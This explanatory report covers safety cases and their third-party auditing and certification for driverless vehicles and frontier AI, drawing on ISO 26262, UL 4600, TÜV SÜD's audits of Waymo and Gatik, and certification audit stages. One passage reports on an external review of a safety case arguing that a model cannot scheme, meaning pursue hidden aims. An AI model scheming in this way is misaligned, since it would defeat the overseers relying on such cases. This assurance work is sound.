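# Third-party auditing and certification of safety cases for AI-enabled and autonomous systems

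## What a safety case is and why outsiders check it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft for decades. Developers now write them for driverless vehicles and have begun writing them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Because the developer usually writes the case for its own system, regulators and customers often want an outsider to check it. Outsiders may audit the developer's working practices, assess the argument, or certify that a product meets stated requirements.

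### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also requires the conclusion to be about an outcome. Following a design standard or running the best available tests gives a developer some evidence of safety, but the developer must still argue that the system is safe enough. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

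The following invented example is part of a safety case for a small driverless shuttle that runs on a university campus at up to 18 km/h.

- Claim: the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian on its path.
- Argument: it needs 7.5 metres to stop, and its sensors detect pedestrians at 10 metres or more.
- Evidence: brake measurements, and logs of detection trials on the campus.
- Context and assumption: paved paths free of ice; nobody steps onto the path less than 7.5 metres ahead.

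A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and in this case it is basic physics. At 18 km/h the shuttle covers 5 metres a second. If half a second passes before the brakes act, it travels 2.5 metres, and gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 5 metres. The context is the set of conditions under which the developer makes the claim, and an assumption is something the developer accepts as true without proof.

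Small changes to the last line of the argument can leave the first unsupported. If ice halves the braking force, the stopping distance grows to 12.5 metres, beyond the 10 metres at which the sensors are known to work. A reviewer who walks the route and sees a tall hedge beside the path has found what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or undercut its evidence.

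Real cases have the same parts in far greater number. Many authors draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format with a differently shaped box for each kind of part. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a method of putting the main claim at the top and dividing it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) quotes a more limited definition from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, in which a safety case is an argument that the safety requirements for an item are complete and that evidence from the development work satisfies them. Completeness is important because a vehicle can meet every requirement on a list that leaves out a hazard.

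### The vehicle, its limits and the organisation behind it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within defined conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling in that task, but not choosing the destination. The defined conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the places, weather, speeds and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. The campus shuttle's ODD would include its paths and top speed, but exclude ice.

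The claim in a safety case holds only inside the ODD. The Commission also defines "unreasonable risk" in terms of the ODD, as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that narrows the ODD therefore has fewer situations to argue about. For automated valet parking, for example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the vehicle to 30 km/h while it parks itself.

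Somebody has to enforce limits of this kind. On winter mornings a member of staff must check for frost, know why it matters and have the authority to leave the shuttle in its garage. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to find and control safety risks over a product's life. Under the 2022 regulation, a manufacturer must show the approval authority that its processes, training and tools are effective, up to date and in use. It must document how it designs, tests and releases the system, collect data on incidents once vehicles are on the road, and update the vehicles where a safety gap appears. It must also show that it carries out periodic independent internal audits of these processes, for example every two years.

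The SMS covers the whole organisation, while the safety case covers one system, and the quality of one does not guarantee the quality of the other. A company can run every process in its SMS and still release a shuttle that fails to detect people in dark coats. Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, are similar to an SMS. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case based on such a framework must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the developer followed it.

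### Where the method came from

Britain's first formal safety cases were produced in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, describes how accidents then led other industries to adopt the idea. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. A major environmental disaster at Seveso, Italy, followed in 1976 and led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to write a report on how a major accident could happen at their site and how they would prevent it.

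The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster destroyed a large North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations. The British government made this law in 1992, according to its Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Railways and defence also acquired their own safety-case rules.

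These regimes departed from an older style of regulation, in which the authorities prescribed the solution. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 British rule that forbade anyone to use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Such a rule is easy to enforce on a machine that the rule-makers understood well. It is of little help with a one-of-a-kind plant, and it gives the operator no reason to look for hazards that the rule-makers missed. In a safety-case regime, the authorities set a goal, typically that risks be as low as is reasonably practicable, and the operator works out how to reach it and defends the answer. The operator is still bound by rules, and Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts an offshore case, running the facility in any other way is an offence.

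Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from preparing the case. One offshore operator discovered while preparing its case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Such examples are some evidence for the method, but they come from a safety official who favoured it, and nobody knows what the operators would have found without it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

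### Why driverless vehicles and AI models need an argument

A crash test suits a car body because the relevant conditions are few and engineers can reproduce them. Driving conditions combine in too many ways to test them all on a track. Ten conditions with ten settings each (rain, glare, the speed of a cyclist and so on) already make ten billion combinations. The European Commission asks manufacturers to supplement performance tests with documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk, citing the complexity of automated driving systems. The 2026 UN rules on driverless vehicles likewise rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

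Machine learning makes the difficulty worse. A hand-written program for the shuttle might contain a line that applies the brakes whenever a scanner measures an object within ten metres. An inspector can read that line and compare it with the specification. A trained neural network has no such line. Engineers supply many labelled images, an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs match the labels, and nobody can point to the number responsible for recognising a person in a wheelchair. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on the same input producing the same output and on engineers understanding how each component behaves. With generative and frontier models, developers discover many capabilities only after training, and behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt.

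Safety cases for such models have no settled form yet. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which the developer claims that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer supports this claim by arguing that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues propose tests for dangerous capabilities and a report by external red-teamers, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice. No capability test can measure a probability of one in ten million a year, so a reviewer has to examine the argument that connects the test results to that figure as well as the results themselves.

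Feakins and colleagues make a more basic complaint about work of this kind, arguing that writers on frontier AI have too often treated the safety case as a justification for release, written after the model is finished. In aerospace, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. The complaint seems right, but what Lee and colleagues describe limits how far it applies, because an engineer cannot design out a capability that nobody foresaw the way one designs out a weak bolt. Developers still choose their training data, training methods and safeguards, and they could defend those choices in the safety case.

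### Who takes part

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages in the use of a safety case. The developer produces it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it, though in practice more parties are involved.

| Party | Part it plays |
|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system, writes the safety case and answers for both |
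| Internal reviewer | Works for the developer, ideally outside the project team, and challenges the case before it leaves the company |
| External auditor | Comes from another organisation and checks the developer's practices against stated criteria; some also assess the argument |
| Certifier | States formally that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements |
| Accreditation body | Checks that auditors and certifiers are competent and impartial for a defined scope |
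| Regulator | Enforces the law and, where the law requires permission, decides whether the system may operate |
| Insurer | Sets a price on the risk of harm and pays claims |
| Public | Rides in the vehicle, walks beside it or uses the model, usually without seeing the case |

One organisation may have several of these roles. A regulator, for instance, sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision. The developer or operator normally writes the case. Wilkinson defends this by arguing that those who create a risk should manage it, and that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it.

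### Bias and reliance

The obvious weakness of that arrangement is that the author knows the desired conclusion before starting. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the official review, describes the aircraft's safety case. The original manufacturers had written it without involving the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated when the case was signed off as complete during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the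 people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and bringing the writing back in-house. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the risk-case method and rejected it. A new name would not change the author's interest in the result. Some developers try openness instead. According to Drive Sweden's *Waymo Publishes a Blueprint for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2023), Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published its approach to building a safety case in 2023, partly to reduce concerns about confirmation bias. Outsiders can criticise a published approach, but they need the case itself and its evidence to judge whether Waymo has applied that approach well to a particular vehicle.

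Even a completely honest author's safety case needs an outside check, because other people have to act on it and cannot repeat the work behind it. The official who permits the campus shuttle, the insurer who covers it and the student who steps in front of it all rely on stopping distances they never measured. Wilkinson holds that the people an installation may affect can have confidence in it only if there is a competent and independent regulator, and that operators prepare their cases more rigorously when they expect a challenge. He also warns that the quality of a case often doesn't match the quality of the installation, since some well-run installations submit poor cases and some poor ones submit cases that make them look better than they are.

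An outside check helps only if the checker looks beyond the documents. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened in practice. He said they confirmed that operators complied with the accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case was adequate.

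## Auditing a process, assessing an argument, certifying a product

People use "audit" for at least four different tasks, including checking that an operator complies with its safety case and checking that the case is adequate. An outsider can check whether an organisation follows its own process, whether its safety case is complete and traceable, whether the argument in the case is true and sufficient, and whether the product behaves as the case claims. These checks need different skills, and a developer can pass any one of them and fail the other three.

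### Four checks on the campus shuttle

Suppose the shuttle operator's written frost procedure requires a member of staff to inspect the paths at seven every winter morning, record the result and keep the shuttle in its garage if there is ice. A process auditor reads the procedure, compares a sample of the entries with weather records, interviews the staff who made them and perhaps watches an inspection. If everything agrees, the auditor can conclude that the operator follows the procedure, at least in the sample. The audit does not establish that the procedure is adequate, because staff could follow it faithfully and still miss ice that forms when rain freezes at four in the afternoon.

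A completeness check examines the safety case as a document. The reviewer starts from the hazard log, which is the developer's list of things that could cause harm, and looks for a claim that addresses each entry. The reviewer then traces each claim through the argument to a measurement or test record, and confirms that the record exists and covers the right version of the software. A listed hazard with no claim about it is a gap, as is a claim that cites a missing report. A pass means that the developer has addressed every hazard on the list and can produce the evidence it cites. However, a reviewer can do most of this without knowing much about how the system works, and the check can't detect a hazard that nobody listed.

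Assessing the argument takes an engineer. Suppose the brake measurements behind the 7.5-metre stopping distance are signed and correctly filed, but the test team made them with an empty shuttle. With twelve people on board, the brakes might manage only 1.5 metres per second squared. The shuttle would still travel 2.5 metres before the brakes act, but would then need another 8.3 metres to stop, nearly 11 metres in all. The detection trials support a range of only 10 metres, so the claim is false even though every link in the safety case is intact. An assessor who passes an argument judges that the evidence supports the claim, and that judgement is only as good as the assessor's knowledge and the match between the evidence and the shuttle that will run in service.

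In a product test, testers put a dummy in the path of a loaded shuttle and measure where the shuttle stops. A pass is direct evidence about behaviour, which none of the other checks provides. It covers only the vehicle and software tested, in the conditions tried. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the conditions the shuttle will meet, so somebody still has to argue that the results hold for the rest, and somebody else has to assess that argument.

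A certifier may rely on one or more of these checks. A certificate for a safety management system rests mainly on process audits, while a certificate for a brake component may rest on product tests. A company with a certified safety management system can truthfully call itself certified even if nobody outside the company has examined its vehicles. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to know what the certifier examined and against which requirements.

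### The confirmation measures of ISO 26262

Carmakers have used a version of these distinctions for years. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of the standard ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It provides for three "confirmation measures", which examiners use to judge how much functional safety a project has achieved.

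| Confirmation measure | What the examiner looks at | What the examiner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | A single work product, such as the safety plan | Whether it gives convincing evidence of its contribution to functional safety |
| Functional safety audit | The project's processes in use | Whether they meet the process objectives |
| Functional safety assessment | A characteristic of the vehicle system or one of its elements | Whether it achieves the objectives of ISO 26262 |

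ISO defines an audit as the "examination of an implemented process with regard to the process objectives", so an auditor who has read only the written procedures has not yet audited anything in this sense. *Management of Functional Safety (ISO 26262)*, by the consultancy Kugler Maag, distinguishes an audit, which checks compliance with the processes, from a functional safety assessment, which evaluates the safety a product has achieved. Before a manufacturer releases a product that needs high safety integrity, such as adaptive cruise control, an independent person must also carry out this assessment. Kugler Maag adds that the measures exist to prevent a project from misinterpreting the standard and cheating.

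How much the standard requires depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D. Engineers derive it from how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The grade also affects how independent the examiner must be.

The functional safety audit is a process audit. The assessment is most like the engineer's judgement on the shuttle's brakes, and the confirmation review applies some of the same judgement to one document at a time. None of these measures is a product test. ISO makes testing part of development, where engineers integrate and validate the system, and the examiners can then use the results.

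A manufacturer that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it shows that the requirement does not apply to its project, or gives a rationale for not complying that has been evaluated under the standard's rules. Examiners therefore spend part of their time judging these justifications, which also takes engineering knowledge.

For driverless vehicles, the more serious limitation of ISO 26262 is its scope. The standard excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. It covers a camera cable that works loose, but not a neural network that mistakes a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow while the camera is working properly, because nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer could therefore pass all three confirmation measures without anyone having examined this kind of error. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses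 it, and UL 4600 was an attempt to cover both kinds of failure in one safety case.

### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit standards organisation that many consumers know from the safety marks on household appliances, published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of an event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was the lead technical contributor, described the work on the 281-page document as "standardizing the safety case" rather than setting out required technology and tests for the product.

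The approach is goal-based. UL lists the topics that a safety case must address, and the developer decides how to address them. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, describe claims as answering "What does safe mean?", arguments as answering "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence as answering "Where's the data?" A developer may use any sensors. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) does require some specific documents, including a hazard log, but developers may use any reasonable method to identify the hazards recorded in the log.

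The claims have to cover more than the vehicle. UL uses "item" to mean the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, which may include infrastructure, support services and maintenance. For the campus shuttle, the item would include the workshop that services the brakes, even if it belongs to another company.

Each clause contains a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", the particular hazards, conditions and pitfalls that the developer should consider. Koopman calls them the "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and the detection of black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. UL grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and the grade determines how good a reason the developer needs for leaving one out. In outline:

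- a mandatory element allows no deviation;
- a required element may drop out only if it cannot apply to the item;
- a highly recommended element may drop out if the developer records a sound reason;
- a recommended element is a suggestion, and the developer needs no reason to pass over it.

When people complain about the length of the standard, Koopman answers that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". The shuttle never leaves the campus, for example, so its developer could set aside prompts about joining a motorway but not those about pedestrians.

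The lists strengthen the completeness check considerably because they give a reviewer several hundred pages of other people's concerns, including some hazards that never occurred to the developer. A reviewer who has only the developer's hazard log can find only the hazards that the developer thought of and then neglected. Reviewers will still miss some hazards, as UL acknowledges. The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive, and UL expects design teams to add to them. It also describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

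UL 4600 contains no performance threshold. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and that it does not benchmark the road testing of prototypes. The developer has to choose figures such as how far from a pedestrian the shuttle must stop and how many injuries per million kilometres are tolerable, and then defend them in the safety case.

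This made sense in 2020, because the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and a number fixed then would probably have been arbitrary or have favoured one company's design. However, it means that conformance cannot serve as a measure of safety. Two developers who tolerate very different levels of risk could both conform, and a city choosing between their shuttles could not tell from their conformance which was safer.

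UL expects the developer to keep measuring after the vehicle is in use. Fratrik and Nneji describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. They show whether the system behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the case still hold. An indicator for the shuttle might be the distance at which its sensors first detect each pedestrian. If that distance began to fall below 10 metres, the argument about stopping would be in doubt, whatever the original assessment had concluded. These measurements test the product continuously, but the test is not independent because the developer collects the data itself.

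### Who does the assessing under UL 4600

UL 4600 divides the examination of the safety case between the development team and an independent assessor. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, last updated in September 2021, experts from the development team make a "substantive technical assessment" of the safety case during the self-assessment. The independent assessor then primarily audits the case for completeness and traceability.

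The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register. The assessor reports how far the developer has conformed to the standard, but not the contents of the safety case, which the developer need not show to the public or to any third party. UL does not award a certificate after the assessment. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

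This arrangement makes some sense, because the people best able to judge whether a network's training images suit the campus paths usually work for the developer. An outside generalist who claimed to have judged the matter afresh might add little more than a signature. But the arrangement leaves the hardest judgement to colleagues of the people who wrote the case. Haddon-Cave's "self-fulfilling prophesies" came from people in that position. An author can overlook a mistake like running the brake test on an empty shuttle, and a completeness check can miss it too, unless a prompt about passenger load happens to lead the assessor back to the measurements.

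An outsider who hears that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 learns that somebody organised the safety argument well and compared it with a long list of hazards. This is useful, but it does not establish whether anyone without a stake in the result also agreed with the argument. That depends on how the developer went about it, and the standard does not require the developer to disclose this.

The second edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), replaced the term "self-audit" with "self-assessment", which suits work that consists mostly of technical judgement. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* also lists changes to the treatment of external and independent assessment. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, added driverless trucks and is the most recent edition listed in the American National Standards Institute's catalogue. A developer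 still needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment to conform, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. Remote assistance staff give a vehicle extra information about a confusing scene while the vehicle's software stays in control.

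For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process. They then made what Waymo calls implementation checks, including several staff interviews, to see whether people applied the policies consistently. Their criteria were a best practice for safety case assessment from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within the engineering society SAE, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. Safety cases are one type of assurance case.

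For remote assistance, the auditors examined training and working practices and observed operations on site for several days. They compared their findings with another AVSC best practice, on the uses of remote assistance. Waymo reports that both programmes met all the criteria.

Waymo describes the requirements of ISO 15026-2 as rigorous, but they concern the form of a case. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) state in the introduction to the current edition that it "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents". It defines how the parts of an assurance case fit together and what each part means. The older edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering systems and software assurance assurance case*, required the parts to exist but also set no requirements for their quality. A safety case built on the empty-shuttle brake test could satisfy either edition.

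Waymo says the audit covered its "processes for managing and assessing its safety case program". This was a process audit that included some checking for completeness. The announcement does not mention any vehicle test, or report that TÜV SÜD judged Waymo's level of risk acceptable or agreed with the argument for any particular vehicle or software release. Bijoy Bhaskaran, TÜV SÜD's director of mobility, spoke of "procedural rigor and implementation evidence", which fairly describes what the auditors examined. Waymo concluded that the remote assistance audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is much more than a review of policies, training and current operations can support.

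Waymo published the auditors' conclusions but not their findings. The announcement does not include the number of interviews, the sample of claims that the auditors followed or the points they raised. A reader cannot tell whether TÜV SÜD found nothing wrong or found several problems that Waymo corrected before the audit ended. The two cases would justify rather different amounts of confidence.

The audit still had some value. A process auditor could have caught what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. An auditor who followed a sample of hazards through to the final meeting would have seen that many were still open, even without knowing anything about fuel leaks. A company also relies on a sound process each time it changes its software, because it cannot commission months of outside review for every release.

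Waymo had a further reason to want this kind of audit. It had already published its method in *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues), which argues that a developer must justify its acceptance criteria, the conditions a system has to meet before release, as well as show that the system meets them. Only someone with access to Waymo's staff and records can find out whether the company follows this method, and TÜV SÜD had at least some of that access.

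The remote assistance audit seems to be the stronger of the two, because auditors who spend several days watching people do the job are observing what they have to judge. The safety case programme is further removed from what passengers care about. Its staff may write claims, collect evidence and record approvals as the policy prescribes, and still set an acceptance criterion too low or misread a simulation. TÜV SÜD could have confirmed everything that Waymo reports without noticing either error.

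Evidence about how the vehicles behave has to come from elsewhere. Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* reported in 2024 that Waymo had published data from 22 million miles of driving. By the company's calculation, its vehicles had 84 per cent fewer crashes with a deployed airbag than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 73 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo released the data so that researchers could replicate the results. The strengths and weaknesses of this comparison do not depend on TÜV SÜD's visit.

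### Argo AI and Gatik

TÜV SÜD had done a narrower audit for another developer four years earlier. Argo AI (2021), then building a self-driving system with Ford and Volkswagen, asked it to audit how the company selected, trained and supervised its test drivers, who take over when a prototype makes a mistake. Using AVSC best practices and SAE's J3018 standard for safe road testing, the auditors reviewed background checks, a four-week course in which instructors introduce faults without warning at a test track, daily briefings, and a rule that drivers rest for at least 15 minutes every two hours. Argo AI passed. The result was useful to people living near its test routes, because an alert driver is the main protection against a faulty prototype, but it provided no evidence about the self-driving system itself.

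In October 2024 Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks between warehouses and shops, announced a much broader assessment. It would cover over 700 "safety portfolios", and Gatik promised to complete it before running trucks at scale with nobody on board. TÜV SÜD was ultimately to confirm that the safety case conformed to UL 4600. Edge Case Research, which had helped UL start the standard, would support Gatik's development and safety engineering.

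On 14 April 2025 Gatik (2025) announced that its safety case evaluation had received "independent validation" from TÜV SÜD. The company then withdrew the announcement and issued a corrected version, which called the review a "preliminary assessment" of Gatik's approach and a "progress checkpoint" (Gatik, 2025). TÜV SÜD had used its internal requirements as the criteria, and compliance with the relevant standards was still to come. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), a progress report dated 20 April, still listed UL 4600 among the areas that the assessment "will focus on". TÜV SÜD had thus reviewed how Gatik planned to build its safety case, an earlier stage than the working programme it later audited at Waymo. The correction also changed Narang's quoted words from "independently-validated audit" to "independent review", but the original phrase remained in a highlighted quotation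 above the corrected text.

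## How an audit is carried out

A certification audit begins with an agreement on what the auditors will examine and ends with a decision by people who took no part in the examination. Gatik's "progress checkpoint" would come early in this sequence.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), usually called ISO 19011, gives general advice on the sequence of an audit, mainly for companies that audit themselves or their suppliers. Certifiers must follow a stricter standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces much of that standard and the clauses ISO/IEC 42006 adds for audits of AI management systems. All three standards concern management systems, so people who assess safety cases also use guidance from safety engineers and the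 driverless-vehicle industry.

### Scope, criteria and version

In this invented example, a manufacturer makes a driverless yard tractor, a short lorry that moves trailers between the parking bays and loading docks of a freight depot. The tractor travels at up to 18 km/h and needs 7.5 metres to stop. The manufacturer claims in the tractor's safety case that it detects a person in its path at 15 metres or more in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. The manufacturer asks a certifier to audit its safety management system and to include the tractor's safety case in the audit.

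Before accepting the work, the certifier asks about the manufacturer's sites, processes and subcontractors, and about any consultants who helped set up the management system. It must also confirm that it is competent to do the audit. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certifier alone decides the audit's objectives, but it discusses the scope and criteria with the client before setting them.

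ISO defines the scope as the "extent and boundaries of an audit", which generally covers places, departments, activities and a period of time. If the scope covered only the manufacturer's head office, the auditor would not check how a contractor labels the training images, including unclear ones such as a blurred figure in the rain. ISO/IEC 42006 reduces this risk by requiring certifiers to ensure that the client's risk assessment covers services partly outside the scope.

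The criteria are the requirements that auditors check the evidence against. They limit what auditors can formally report, because a certifier has to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. If the manufacturer chose only ISO 26262, an auditor who noticed that the tractor missed people in rain might have no requirement to cite, because that standard covers only malfunctions. ISO 21448 would supply one. In April 2026, a revised UN working text added ISO 21448 and two Chinese standards to the references for one part of the safety management system audit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Additional examples of standards for the safety promotion aspect* (2026).

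It also helps to know when the parties fixed the criteria. AVSC (2025) published its best practice on safety case assessment on 14 October, weeks before Waymo announced the result of its audit. The audit took several months, so TÜV SÜD presumably either used a draft or made that comparison near the end. Waymo does not say which.

For a safety case, the parties must also agree on the exact version of the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends that the top claim identify the system and model versions, the hardware, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. "The yard tractor" is too vague, because the same software may perform worse on a tractor whose camera sits lower and catches more spray from the wheels. The agreement might instead specify software release 4.2, a particular camera and its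 mounting height, and the depot where the tractor works.

The safety case also has versions. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for Britain's independent safety assessors, allows an assessor to read drafts, but the assessment applies to the final version. If engineers finish the case for release 4.2 of a tractor's software just as the depot installs release 4.3, the assessor can produce a sound opinion about a release the tractor no longer runs.

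### Stage 1: documents and readiness

ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides a first certification audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents to learn how the management system is meant to work and whether the client is ready for stage 2. They tell the client about anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2, and the certifier takes account of the time the client needs to resolve it. If there are serious concerns, stage 2 can be postponed or cancelled. For AI management systems, NABCB also requires the auditors to report their stage 1 results in writing and the certifier to review that report before deciding to proceed.

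This warning gives clients time to repair a weak process or, if they are less honest, to tidy the records. Auditors in stage 2 therefore have good reason to check each document's creation date as well as its contents.

Auditing a safety case takes more preparation than auditing a set of procedures, because the assessor has to understand the system before planning the work. The ISA Working Group asks the assessor to decide how rigorous to be in coverage (how many strands of the argument to examine) and depth (how far to follow each strand towards its evidence). The rigour should be in proportion to the likelihood that the safety case contains important errors and the greatest harm the system could do.

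The assessor must not take the level of risk from the safety case. The conclusion of the tractor's case is that the risk to people is very small. An assessor who did only a light review for that reason could easily miss the mistake that made the risk look small.

One recent assessment of an AI safety case followed a similar order. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers an argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims. After some background reading, each of six reviewers read the case independently and noted concerns in no fixed format. The team then examined the case's scope, the decision it was meant to support and its logic, before dividing up the work of weighing the evidence and searching for counterclaims. The review took about four person-months. Reading independently first is a sensible precaution because a confident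 colleague can easily steer the others towards the same few problems.

### Stage 2: what people do

In stage 2 the auditors check whether people follow the documents. They start with an opening meeting, where they confirm the plan and explain how they will sample. They then use at least three methods: interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the information they collect becomes audit evidence only once they have verified it. If a test engineer says that the team measures rainfall in every trial, the auditors can look for the rain gauge's readings in the test records and then watch the team prepare a trial.

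Interviews, observation and records each have weaknesses as audit evidence. People being interviewed may describe the procedure they ought to follow, and people being watched tend to take more care than usual. Records made months before the visit are harder to tailor to the audit, but they show only what someone chose to write down. Staff also know where the auditors are, because each auditor normally has a guide, who may be a client employee. The guide arranges visits and may witness the audit on the client's behalf, but must not influence it.

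The timing of a visit can matter as much as the method. NABCB requires certifiers to consider shift work when they plan an audit. At the depot, darkness, rain and tired staff coincide at night, so an auditor who arrives at ten on a dry morning will see very little of the conditions that the rain claim covers.

Auditors can do part of the work remotely. According to ISO, the main changes in the 2026 edition of ISO 19011 expand its advice on remote auditing. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to analyse the risks beforehand and to state in the plan and the report where it uses remote methods. An auditor can inspect the manufacturer's software history as easily over a shared screen as in the office. In a remote inspection of the yard, however, the employee carrying the camera decides what the auditor sees.

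If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must inform the client and, if possible, the certifier, without waiting for the report. They may then change the audit plan or end the audit.

### Tracing a claim down to its evidence

The general standards give auditors little help in deciding which parts of a safety argument to follow. AVSC addresses this with a 21-page best practice containing principles, assessment criteria and examples, intended to help reviewers find gaps, weigh uncertainty and judge whether arguments are credible and well supported. Beuse (2025) explains in *Guiding the Industry* that the best practice concentrates on the lowest-level claims, the detailed, testable statements that rest directly on evidence. Beuse works at Aurora, a driverless-truck company that contributed to the best practice. The method suits GSN and other ways of setting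 out a case, since they all have such claims at the bottom.

Starting with the lowest-level claims gives auditors something definite to check, but it is a weaker test of whether those claims together support the top-level claim. For example, the safety case for an autonomous tractor may have excellent evidence for its detection range and stopping distance but no claim about a person who steps out from between two trailers 5 metres ahead.

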